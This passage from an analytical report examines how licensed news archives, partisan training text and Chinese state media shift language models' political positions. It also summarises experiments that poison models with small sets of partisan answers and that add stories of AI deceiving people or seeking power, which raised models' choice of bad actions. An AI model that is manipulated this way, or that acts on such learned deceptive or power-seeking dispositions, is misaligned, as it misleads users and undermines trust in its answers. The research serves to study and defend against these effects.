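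Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and towards liberal positions, and right-leaning text did the opposite. For RoBERTa, the average changes were as follows.

| Training text | Change in social score | Change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |

Feng and colleagues suggest that news had more effect on economic positions because newspapers often cover the economy, while political arguments on social media are more often about social issues. If so, a licensed archive would be more likely to affect a model's answers on taxes than on abortion. The evidence is weak because it comes from a difference of 0.29 points in one model.

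The averages are probably smaller than some of the individual changes behind them. Left-leaning Reddit posts alone moved RoBERTa's social score by 6 points, from 2.97 to −3.03. The published average of the three changes that include this one is 1.60, but it would be at least 2 if changes in opposite directions had not cancelled out. If the changes from left-leaning and right-leaning news also cancelled out, a single news corpus may have moved the model further than the average in the table.

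The team also tried to make RoBERTa politically extreme by training it on more partisan text and for more passes, up to 20. Its economic scores stayed close to the centre, and its social scores changed somewhat but did not approach either end of the scale. Repeating a slanted corpus therefore seems to have diminishing returns, although a corpus this small cannot show where the effect of several billion tokens would level off.

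The dates of the articles also mattered. When Feng and colleagues split each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, most of the models trained on the later text were further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text. Two licensed archives from the same newspaper could therefore have different effects if only one included articles published after 2016.

### What the scores can and cannot show

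RoBERTa has about 125 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of a modern assistant, and neither model had been trained to hold a conversation. GPT-2 often failed to address the question. Given the statement that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker, it replied that there is "a great diversity of women entrepreneurs". Human annotators found no clear stance in 30 of 110 sampled replies, and the researchers discarded the replies to which their software assigned the lowest confidence.

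The questionnaire also distorts the results. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics have complained of its vague statements, unclear scoring and libertarian bias. Their method also counted an answer as strong agreement once the probability of the words for agreeing exceeded that of the words for disagreeing by 0.3, so a tiny change in the model could move an answer a whole step on the scale. They found the scores only moderately stable when they reworded the statements or the instructions, and they gave no margin of error for the average changes. The direction of the shifts is believable because it recurs across models and corpora, but the figure of 0.64 can't be assumed to hold for a commercial model.

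### From tweets to written answers

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets from Democratic users and another on as many from Republican users, with ten passes over each set. Each copy wrote 1,000 continuations of phrases such as "Dr. Fauci is the", and software rated how positive they were. The researchers used these ratings to predict which party's supporters felt more warmly about 30 people and groups in a 2020 survey. The best version was right 97% of the time. A version trained on the tweets without GPT-2's original pretraining was right 91% of the time.

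That is an impressive match, but the simpler method of searching the tweets for each surname and averaging their tone came close, at 93%. Always answering "Democrats" would have given 70%. Between 65% and 70% of the tweets that the best version generated were copied from its training data. Jiang and colleagues showed that a model can reproduce the attitudes in a corpus after ten passes of training on that corpus alone. They compared the two copies of the model with each other, so their accuracy figure does not measure how far either had moved from the original GPT-2.

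Larger models responded less readily to raw text. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained Llama 3 (about 8 billion parameters) and Mistral (about 7 billion) on posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. Training on unstructured posts was an inefficient way to move a model on the Political Compass. The team then had another model filter the posts and write an instruction that each one could answer. Training on 9,000 of these pairs of instructions and posts from the right, or 11,000 from the left, moved the models clearly in the intended direction. The team graphed each model's path but reported no averages.

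The form in which a developer uses a licensed archive may therefore matter as much as the archive's slant. Articles in their original form resemble the posts that had little effect, while articles that a model has rewritten as questions and answers resemble the text that did have an effect. The comparison is imperfect because the questionnaire also uses a question-and-answer format, and a model could absorb attitudes from raw posts without expressing them in that format.

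In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) extended this kind of training to positions from progressive left to conservative right. They found that training three models shifted them far more than telling them which position to take.

The most dramatic results come from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*. They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, each under 100 words, to about 6,000 questions on six topics. Then they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic. Those answers total less than 100,000 words, fewer than a newspaper prints in a day if it runs 200 stories of 600 words.

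Chen and colleagues scored the models from −1 (every answer leaned left) to +1 (every answer leaned right). Before training, both models leaned left on most topics. After training on right-leaning answers, some of GPT-3.5's scores moved by nearly 2 points, the maximum possible. The lean also spread across topics. For example, training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race made it lean strongly right on science.

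These shifts overstate what an ordinary user would see. The template for collecting answers called for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology", so it measured which side the model took when pushed to take one. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and graded the results, although the Political Compass and a second grader showed shifts in the same direction. Most importantly, each training example stated a political position outright, whereas most news articles take no side and even slanted ones seldom state the author's position on a policy such as rent control.

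### Share of the text or number of documents

If the effect of slanted text depends on its share of the training data, a single newspaper will have almost no effect in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. But if the effect depends on the number of slanted documents, a few thousand articles could matter however large the corpus is.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how many partisan examples it takes to shift a model. They trained Llama 2 on answers about gender and sexuality and tested it on other topics. A hundred left-leaning answers pushed its scores on economics and race close to −1, and 400 more added little. A hundred right-leaning answers moved it substantially to the right on the same two topics, but barely on immigration. They then mixed 1,000 partisan answers with 10,000 or 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. Even at about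 2% of the mixture, the partisan answers shifted the model substantially.

The evidence for the share comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took 200 survey questions to which Democrats and Republicans most often gave different answers, and reworded part of this set 25 times for training. Eleven versions of the training data paired the questions with the Democratic answer in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of cases. After training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they calculated

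$$\text{Agreement}=\frac{n_D}{n_D+n_R}$$

where *n<sub>D</sub>* and *n<sub>R</sub>* are the numbers of questions on which a model gave the Democratic and the Republican answer. A score of 0.5 means that it favours neither party.

The models leaned towards the side with more answers in the training data. On reworded training questions, they exaggerated a Democratic majority in the data, giving Democratic answers even more often than the data did. On questions outside the training data, the lean changed mainly as the Democratic share rose from 30% to 70%, then levelled off. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, as many current assistants do, but they still leaned towards the side with more answers.

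Raising the Democratic share also raises the number of Democratic answers, so this design does not fully separate the two explanations. The balanced mixture is more informative because half of its answers were Democratic, yet most models trained on it ended up close to 0.5. Many partisan answers had little net effect when the mixture contained as many from the other side.

The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of partisan text depends on its share of the text that takes a side on a given question, such as rent control, rather than its share of all text. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, partisan answers made up 2% of all the text but probably most of the text that took political positions. Alpaca was not wholly neutral, since training on it alone moved the model somewhat to the left. Liu and colleagues also added general tasks to their data, and the exaggerated lean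 remained. On this reading, the small political portion of a corpus, including other newspapers, dilutes an archive's influence far more than the rest of the corpus does, including material such as programming exercises.

Both experiments used short answers in post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead added documents to pretraining, and these were about how AI systems behave rather than party politics. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and the added documents made up about 1% of the total. One model received stories of AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and another received stories of AI systems that behave well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant.

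| Text about AI in the training data | Bad actions chosen, questions with matching documents | Bad actions chosen, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Added text that makes up only 1% of a corpus can change a model's choices a great deal. However, stories about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than the same amount of text about dangerous AI. One explanation is that the web already contains many stories about dangerous AI but few about well-behaved AI. By the same logic, adding a conservative archive to a corpus that already leans left would have more effect than adding a liberal archive of the same size.

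A newspaper archive would still contain much less material favoring any one answer than the added stories did, because few newspapers have printed thousands of articles arguing for the same answer to a single question, such as one about childcare. Tice and colleagues commissioned about 2,800 documents for each test question and each direction, and every document showed an AI system choosing one of the two actions and explained why.

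### Training on one source and mixing it with others

Continued pretraining on a single source exaggerates what the same text would do in a full corpus, because no other text pulls the model back. Suppose that a newspaper follows the words "rent caps" with a warning about housing supply 80% of the time, while other sources do so 40% of the time. A model that fits its training data well will give such a warning a probability of

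$$p=q\,p_{\text{news}}+(1-q)\,p_{\text{rest}}$$

where *q* is the newspaper's share of the passages that begin this way. If the model trains only on the newspaper, *q* is 1 and the probability moves towards 80%. If *q* is 8%, roughly what one pass in mid-training gave the pro-market newspaper in the dilution example, the probability is 43%. If *q* is 0.06%, as it was in pretraining, the probability is 40.02%. The newspaper's text is identical in all three cases.

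A model trained on a mixed corpus can also learn to associate a slant with its source. A house style, a byline or a familiar opening makes the model more likely to continue a sentence as the newspaper would, and without those cues it writes more like its other sources. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) illustrates this with the base model of Llama 3.1. Given a sentence beginning with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the model praised free enterprise and limited government. Given one about the American Civil Liberties Union, it continued as "we" and wrote about the rights of prisoners. A user who asks an assistant about rent control supplies no such cue. When one newspaper makes up all the training text, learning which cues identify it doesn't improve the model's predictions, so the slant is more likely to appear with or without them.

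The timing also differs, because continued pretraining puts the partisan text last, and later text seems to have more influence. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their added documents by including them only in the final 10% of training. Feng and colleagues also measured their models straight after training on the partisan text, whereas a commercial developer would go on to post-training.

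Other differences could make a real archive's effect larger than the experiments suggest. The archive may be hundreds of times larger than the Reddit corpora that Feng and colleagues used, and Chen and colleagues found that larger models shifted more easily than smaller ones. Because of these differences, multiplying the old scores by a newspaper's share of a modern corpus would not give a reliable forecast. Mid-training on a small mixture rich in news would resemble the experiments most closely, and a single pass over the archive in pretraining would resemble them least.

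### Whether a lean survives post-training

The best evidence that a lean can survive post-training also comes from Tice and colleagues, because their models differed only in their earlier training data. All of them were then post-trained on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

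The opposite lean, toward bad behaviour, did not last. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. The researchers suspect that early exposure made the behaviour easier to correct, though other ways of adding such text did cause lasting harm. Post-training may have left the good lean in place partly because its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and contained little about AI systems seeking power.

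*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that post-training determines a model's political dispositions. The study tracked how four base models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics. One Llama 3 model was trained separately on two datasets, neither designed to teach a view on immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older ChatGPT, raised the model's probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca instead raised support for immigration by 15 points and left neutrality almost unchanged.

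The next stage, in which models learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually changed these positions much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to common datasets, where the two answers tend to take the same side and differ mainly in style. Their results show that example answers can quickly replace a base model's position. Because they did not vary the pretraining text, the results don't show whether two models with different pretraining would end up with the same positions.

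How much of a lean post-training removes may depend on what the post-training teaches. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that learned compassion for animals in mid-training. Training them to be helpful weakened this value, while training them to write code preserved it, and the pattern held for two datasets and two training methods. Feng and colleagues had earlier found that a lean persisted through narrower training. They trained their versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. The version trained on left-leaning news then scored higher than the version trained on right-leaning news on posts attacking LGBTQ+ people (90.2 against 88.9) and lower on posts attacking Christians (87.8 against 89.6).

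The training method also affects how easily a political lean can be removed. Liu and colleagues gave eleven copies of a Llama model different leans, from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and then tried to remove them. Training on more example answers, split about evenly between the parties, brought every copy back to neutral. Training on evenly split preference pairs left the copies close to where they had started, and a strong lean disappeared only when the pairs clearly favoured the other party. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning did not restore neutrality with any mixture of data. These leans came from post-training, so one acquired from a few thousand articles in pretraining might be easier to remove.

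Pretraining can also affect the reward models that developers use in post-training. A reward model scores answers so that the assistant can learn to produce better ones, and developers usually build it from a base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built from Llama with ones built from Google's Gemma. The two families differed in how much they favoured words about agency, such as ambition, over words about communion, such as warmth. More training data narrowed the gap, but in some reward models it was still large after more than 630,000 human preferences. These are broad values rather than policy positions, so the finding is only indirectly relevant to a newspaper's slant.

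A political lean can also remain in a model without showing in its usual answers. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 before and after post-training. The base model wrote that abortion access "should be a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, would be a disaster. The finished assistant summarised arguments on both sides. Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to look for a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. The direction remained after post-training, but the assistant's scores along it covered less than a quarter of the base model's range. Tam derived the direction from the finished assistant, which makes the base model's scores hard to interpret politically.

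Manipulating the assistant along this direction could still produce partisan text, so post-training had made its answers neutral without removing what it had learned about the parties. Such knowledge is not itself a disposition. But an assistant that gives both sides when it writes freely may still favour one when a questionnaire forces it to agree or disagree. Tam argues that this explains why many researchers find a left lean in finished models. A test with only one format could therefore miss a licensed archive's effect, or find one that users rarely encounter.

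These experiments make it likely that post-training weakens a political lean from pretraining, especially when the example answers used in post-training cover the same political questions. Ceron and colleagues saw stances persist in Olmo 3, but its example answers leaned the same way as its pretraining text. If a conservative archive were added to that pretraining text, most of the example answers would lean the other way from the archive.

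A lean may also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including one of school mathematics problems. None of the questions asked about political opinions. They then trained smaller models on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller models' political answers differed in the same direction as those of their teacher models. If an archive had shifted one of the older models that wrote training text for GPT-6 Astra, it could in principle affect Astra too, even if Astra never trained on the archive. However, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher models strong leans, and a single newspaper would probably produce a much weaker one.

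## State media as a test of institutional influence

Slanted government news has been reaching language models for years without any contract, because state media is usually free to read and easy to copy. This is the closest documented case of institutions shifting models through the news they produce. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines it in six connected studies. The first five concern China, where the government sends newspapers scripts to print, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

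Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results have other possible explanations, but they argue that state influence on training data best fits all six sets of results.

### State wording on unrelated websites

In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for government wording in training data. They started with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to central government scripts. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both sets of articles state-coordinated.

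They compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl. Of its 189 million documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article to count as a match. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Documents about football or the weather matched at around the overall rate.

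Most matched documents share only some passages with a state-coordinated article, so a match does not mean that the whole document is propaganda. Human coders checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold, and each coder judged that in at least 85% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news website. The sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company and a site for reading fiction. Official wording had therefore spread far beyond the newspapers that first printed it. Quotations spread in a similar way in Russia. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* (2025) estimates that state-controlled media caused about 24% of the cases in which other Russian outlets repeated a quotation that state media had already used.

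Waight and colleagues also compare the state's presence in CulturaX with Wikipedia's. The dataset contains about 41 times as many matched documents as pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site, but this ratio counts state text wherever it was copied and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was about 12.

The second study tested whether commercial models had learned this wording. The researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. Many of the state phrases are slogans, such as those about the "Four Consciousnesses". Completing a slogan shows that a model has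 learned it, but the model could have learned it from any site that repeats it.

### A training experiment with two controls

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. As in the experiments on partisan news, the researchers used continued pretraining, this time on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news and two more on control corpora.

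The first control corpus consisted of other news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. If scripted news shifted the model further than this corpus did, the shift could not be due simply to training on Chinese newspapers. The second was a length-matched random sample of Chinese web documents that had little or no overlap with state-coordinated articles. It measured the effect of Chinese text in general.

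The researchers then trained every copy on the same 6,706 example instructions, almost all in English, so that it could answer questions. The table summarises their translations of the models' answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese.

| Additional training text | Answer after 64,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| None | China is autocratic, with power concentrated in the central government |
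| General Chinese web text | China is autocratic and led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | China is not autocratic, and its system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | China is not autocratic but a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

Training on each of the three corpora made the model's answers about China more favourable to its government. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general web text. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. GPT-4o judged the answers to 144 questions about China.

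The 6,400 examples held at most 512 tokens each, so they total no more than 3.3 million tokens. The Bonnier archive is about 2,600 times as large.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much, so the researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately. Scripted news again had the largest effect.

The controls make it likely that something about scripted news matters beyond its language and its origin in Chinese newspapers. But the topic categories used for matching were as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may have praised leaders more often partly because more of them were about leaders. The comparison also leaves out much of the state's influence, because the unscripted articles came from newspapers that the state controls too.

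One of the journal's referees objected that commercial models do not train almost entirely on propaganda. In a real corpus, government text is a small part of the Chinese material and is mixed with neutral and even critical writing. Waight and colleagues reply that the experiment demonstrates a plausible mechanism and does not imitate commercial training. They add that their model was trained on the state text last, which probably increased the text's influence.

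This objection applies even more strongly to a licensed archive in English. Llama 2's training data contained little Chinese text to counteract the new articles, whereas an English-language newspaper would join trillions of tokens of other English text. However, the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters.

Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, because they share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and smaller in English. A licensed archive may therefore have the most influence in the language of its articles.

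When the researchers translated the example instructions used in post-training into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank. Post-training seems to weaken a slant more when it is in the same language as the slanted text. Developers of English-language assistants do a great deal of post-training in English, which would help correct any slant from a licensed English archive. Post-training might do little to correct the slant from an archive in a language with few example answers.

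### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so their fourth study compared the models' answers in two languages. If state media has influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable when the question is in Chinese, because the model then draws more on Chinese text.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that both in each pair appeared in the same language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair, without knowing which language the questions had been asked in. They picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

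A larger set of questions, with language models judging the answers, gave similar results. The Chinese answer was the more favourable one in 88.2% of comparisons with Claude Opus and 84.0% with GPT-4o. The figures were lower for GPT-3.5 (72.6%) and Claude Sonnet (68.8%). For both Anthropic and OpenAI, the percentage was higher for the larger model.

The gap is good evidence that the language of a question affects a model's apparent politics. It is weaker evidence of state media's influence, because Chinese text could be more favourable to China for other reasons, including its writers' own views. Some of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This is consistent with the influence of Chinese state media, but also with other differences between what people write in Chinese and in English.

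The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with 952 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked on ChatGPT and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, the models' answers were more favourable in Chinese. The researchers also examined a small sample of Chinese-speaking users' conversations with ChatGPT about Chinese politics. In nearly half of them, users wanted it to write something for them, such as a school essay or a work document. A slant in the model's answers could therefore reach people who had never used the model.

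Models made in China are a poor test of the effect of training data. DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o did for 99% of the questions. But *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so the developer may have produced the difference deliberately. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation rules all at once, and outsiders cannot easily separate them. Chinese content rules are less likely to explain the results from American models.

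### Thirty-seven countries and their press

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, both in its national language and in English. They compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by Reporters Without Borders.

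Answers in the national language tended to be more favourable, relative to those in English, in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the OpenAI models were, if anything, more critical in the national language.

Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways, and several have languages with little text online. A model might give more favorable answers in a language it handles badly. To check this, the researchers asked models about the United States and China in the same languages. The relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, so a general tendency to answer favorably in those languages is an unlikely explanation.

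The original audits used models from 2024 or earlier. Messing, a co-author of the study, repeated the main audits on 2026 models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

The correlation measures how consistently favourable answers decline as press freedom rises, not by how much. The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases from memory. Some of that increase is expected because larger models tend to memorise more of everything. Still, two years of work on making models safer and more capable had not removed the difference between languages.

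### How much of each language comes from state media

The October 2026 study *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measures how much state media appears in training data for many languages. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles extracted from FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2. The study's definition of state media includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as outlets whose content a government controls.

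In English, all these outlets together supplied between about 0.2% and 0.6% of the pages. In some smaller languages they supplied far more.

| Language | State media's share of web pages | Part of that share from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | None |
| Serbian in Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | None |
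| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | None |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media supplied 1.0% of the Russian pages and only 0.2% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% of documents that matched state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, but the two studies used different corpora and methods. WorldStateMedia counts pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues searched for the articles' wording on any site. Counting web addresses would likewise understate the presence of a licensed publisher whose stories other sites reprint.

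The composition of English state media has also changed, with government-controlled outlets supplying 39% of its pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Using outlet labels from 2022 instead of 2025, the rise is from 33% to 82%. Much of the recent change came from independent outlets, which began blocking crawlers in 2024 while controlled outlets mostly kept allowing them. A licence with an independent broadcaster could restore some of its text, just as a licence with a moderate newspaper can when its rivals block crawlers.

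The same study tested retrieval by giving models state media articles along with questions about disputed territories. The articles shifted answers towards the publishing country's claims, particularly when they were written in English for foreign readers. An agreement that covers only display could therefore still affect the answers users receive.

### Removing propaganda before training

Developers can filter out state media, as the Latvian company Tilde did for a model that covers 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the company first excluded websites on lists of banned propaganda outlets, including one kept by Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so Tilde used software to sort that text into 200 topics and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics,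 history, war or LGBT people. This step discarded about 5% of the Russian documents.

The second step was necessary because propaganda spreads beyond the sites that produce it. In the Chinese data, a filter that removed every known government and news site would have left 88% of the matched documents in place. But sorting by topic would probably also remove an independent Russian journalist's account of the war, leaving the model with less Russian text of any kind on the subject. Bergmanis and colleagues tested their model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, so their results do not show whether its answers about the war changed.

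A developer can control the influence of a licensed archive more easily than that of state media, because the publisher delivers the archive as a separate, labelled collection. The developer can measure its slant, use it less often in training or add articles from a rival publisher. Copies on other websites would remain, but a paywalled newspaper should have far fewer of them than a government slogan does.

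### Where the comparison with licensing fails

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution should have the most influence when it produces a large amount of a particular kind of content, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Chinese state media meets the first two conditions and part of the third, because Chinese is largely confined to one country but is not scarce online. An English-language newspaper usually meets none of the three.

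The state's wording appears in 3% to 24% of the CulturaX documents about particular leaders and institutions. The pro-market newspaper in the earlier example supplied 0.06% of the pretraining text that took a side on economic policy, and 8% of such text in mid-training. These shares measure different things, but the gap is large enough that a newspaper could approach the state's prominence only if the developer placed the newspaper's archive in a small, selective training stage.

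Chinese newspapers printed the same script, whereas a single newspaper's reporters, columnists and successive editors contradict one another. Coverage is closer to the Chinese case when one owner imposes a political line on many titles. The closest match might be those titles' coverage of a single subject in which the owner has a commercial interest, such as media regulation.

Censorship also removes opposing text from the Chinese internet, which no publisher can do to its competitors. When rival newspapers block AI crawlers, the text available for training shrinks in a somewhat similar way, but a newspaper's critics can still publish elsewhere, and other sites will discuss what they wrote.

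State media also differs from a licensed archive in how its wording is repeated. The state's wording appears on unrelated sites, so a model cannot associate it with one house style, as it can with an archive's wording. Training on each archive article seven times would give the archive more weight, but the model could still associate the wording with its source.

Crawlers have usually already collected text that is widely copied, so a licence is unlikely to add much new text that is repeated as widely as Chinese state wording.

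Finally, the studies measured how favourable models were to a government and its leaders, not their positions on issues such as taxes, abortion or rent control. State media covers the same few subjects every day and almost always takes the same side, whereas a newspaper spreads its opinions over hundreds of issues. A newspaper's effect on any one issue should therefore be smaller, even if the total amount of text is the same.

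### A small language with one large publisher

The comparison works better in a language where one licensed publisher supplies much of the text. Bergmanis and colleagues list how many unique tokens they had in each language, which gives an idea of how much an archive could matter. The table covers the newspaper archive of 1.75 billion tokens from the earlier example and another a tenth as large, assuming none of the articles were already in the corpus.

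| Language | Tokens in TildeOpen's data | Share with the large archive added | Share with the small archive added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 397.4 billion | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Swedish | 26.1 billion | 6% | 0.7% |
| Latvian | 9.8 billion | 15% | 2% |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion | 51% | 9% |

A newspaper in Iceland is unlikely to have an archive as large as the first one, but even the smaller archive would supply 9% of the Icelandic text, a larger share than state media supplies of the Belarusian text. The archive's share of the political text would probably be higher. The shares are rough, partly because the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

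The Swedish figures resemble a real case, the Bonnier archive. At 8.5 billion tokens, it would make up about a quarter of the Swedish text if it were all new. The share could be smaller, because some of the archive was probably already on the open web and a large AI company may have more Swedish text than Tilde did.

Efforts to treat small languages fairly can add to the effect. Bergmanis and colleagues showed their model the Latvian text 2.35 times on average. Repeating all the Latvian text gives a publisher in it more weight in the model as a whole, though the publisher's share of the Latvian text stays the same. The team also balanced the languages more evenly in the last quarter of training, when text seems to have more influence.

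Norwegian Nynorsk shows that an institution can supply much of a language's text without producing the pro-government answers seen in countries with controlled media. Independent public media supplies 7.7% of its web pages, about the same as state media's share in Belarusian. Yet Norway is among the countries with the freest press, where Waight and colleagues found no general tendency towards favourable answers in the national language. (They tested Norwegian, probably in its more common written form, Bokmål.) Such an institution could still influence models' positions on domestic policy, which the audit did not measure.

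English text also limits a dominant publisher's influence, because models carry over much of what they learn from one language to another. Waight and colleagues examined this with childhood vaccines, for which each country's health authorities publish their own schedule. They asked models in each country's language when a child should receive a particular dose. In every language, the most common answer followed the American schedule.

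Among countries whose schedules differ from the American one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the local answer when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in the country. The estimated rate of local answers was 8% where 60% of speakers lived there and 16.8% where 98% did. Local institutions had more influence in languages concentrated in one country, but even in those languages the model usually gave an answer from elsewhere.

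A dominant publisher would probably have the least influence on questions that people debate everywhere, such as abortion or free markets, because the model has learned positions on these from English text. It would have more influence on questions that writers discuss almost entirely in the local language, such as a change to Icelandic fishing quotas or a dispute over rents in Riga. Its influence would also depend heavily on the rest of the national press. If AI companies license only the largest publisher and its competitors block crawlers, few other professional accounts of a local dispute will be available for training. If the competitors stay open, or license their articles collectively as Danish publishers want to, the model will learn from several accounts of the same events.

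## What audits of deployed assistants show

If licensed articles have shifted a model's politics, the effect should show up in the answers that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini already give. Some researchers tally the outlets an assistant cites when it answers questions about the news. Others ask about contested issues without web search, so that the answer comes from the model itself. Only the second approach measures political disposition, because a licence can change what an assistant cites without changing the model.

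### *The Guardian*, GB News and the missing BBC

In October and November 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the questions, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the questions. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) covers more than 2,500 links.

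ChatGPT used *The Guardian* as a source in 58% of its answers, far more than any other outlet. Reuters, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times* came next. It cited *The Telegraph* in 4% of answers, GB News (a right-leaning broadcaster) in 3%, *The Sun* in 1%, and the *Daily Mail* and the BBC in none. IPPR's headline was therefore that ChatGPT drew more on GB News than on the BBC, the UK's most popular and trusted news outlet.

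With 100 questions, 3% means about three answers, and repeating the test could plausibly have given anything from one to eight. A single citation of GB News would have supported the same headline. The BBC's absence is a firmer finding because it has an obvious cause. The BBC blocks AI crawlers, and in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company respects publishers' choice to keep their content out of ChatGPT's responses.

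Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that IPPR also counted links. *The Guardian* accounted for 27% of ChatGPT's links to publishers and 37% of Gemini's, while the BBC accounted for 41% of AI Overviews' and 31% of Perplexity's. On average, each tool's top outlet was four times as prominent as its second.

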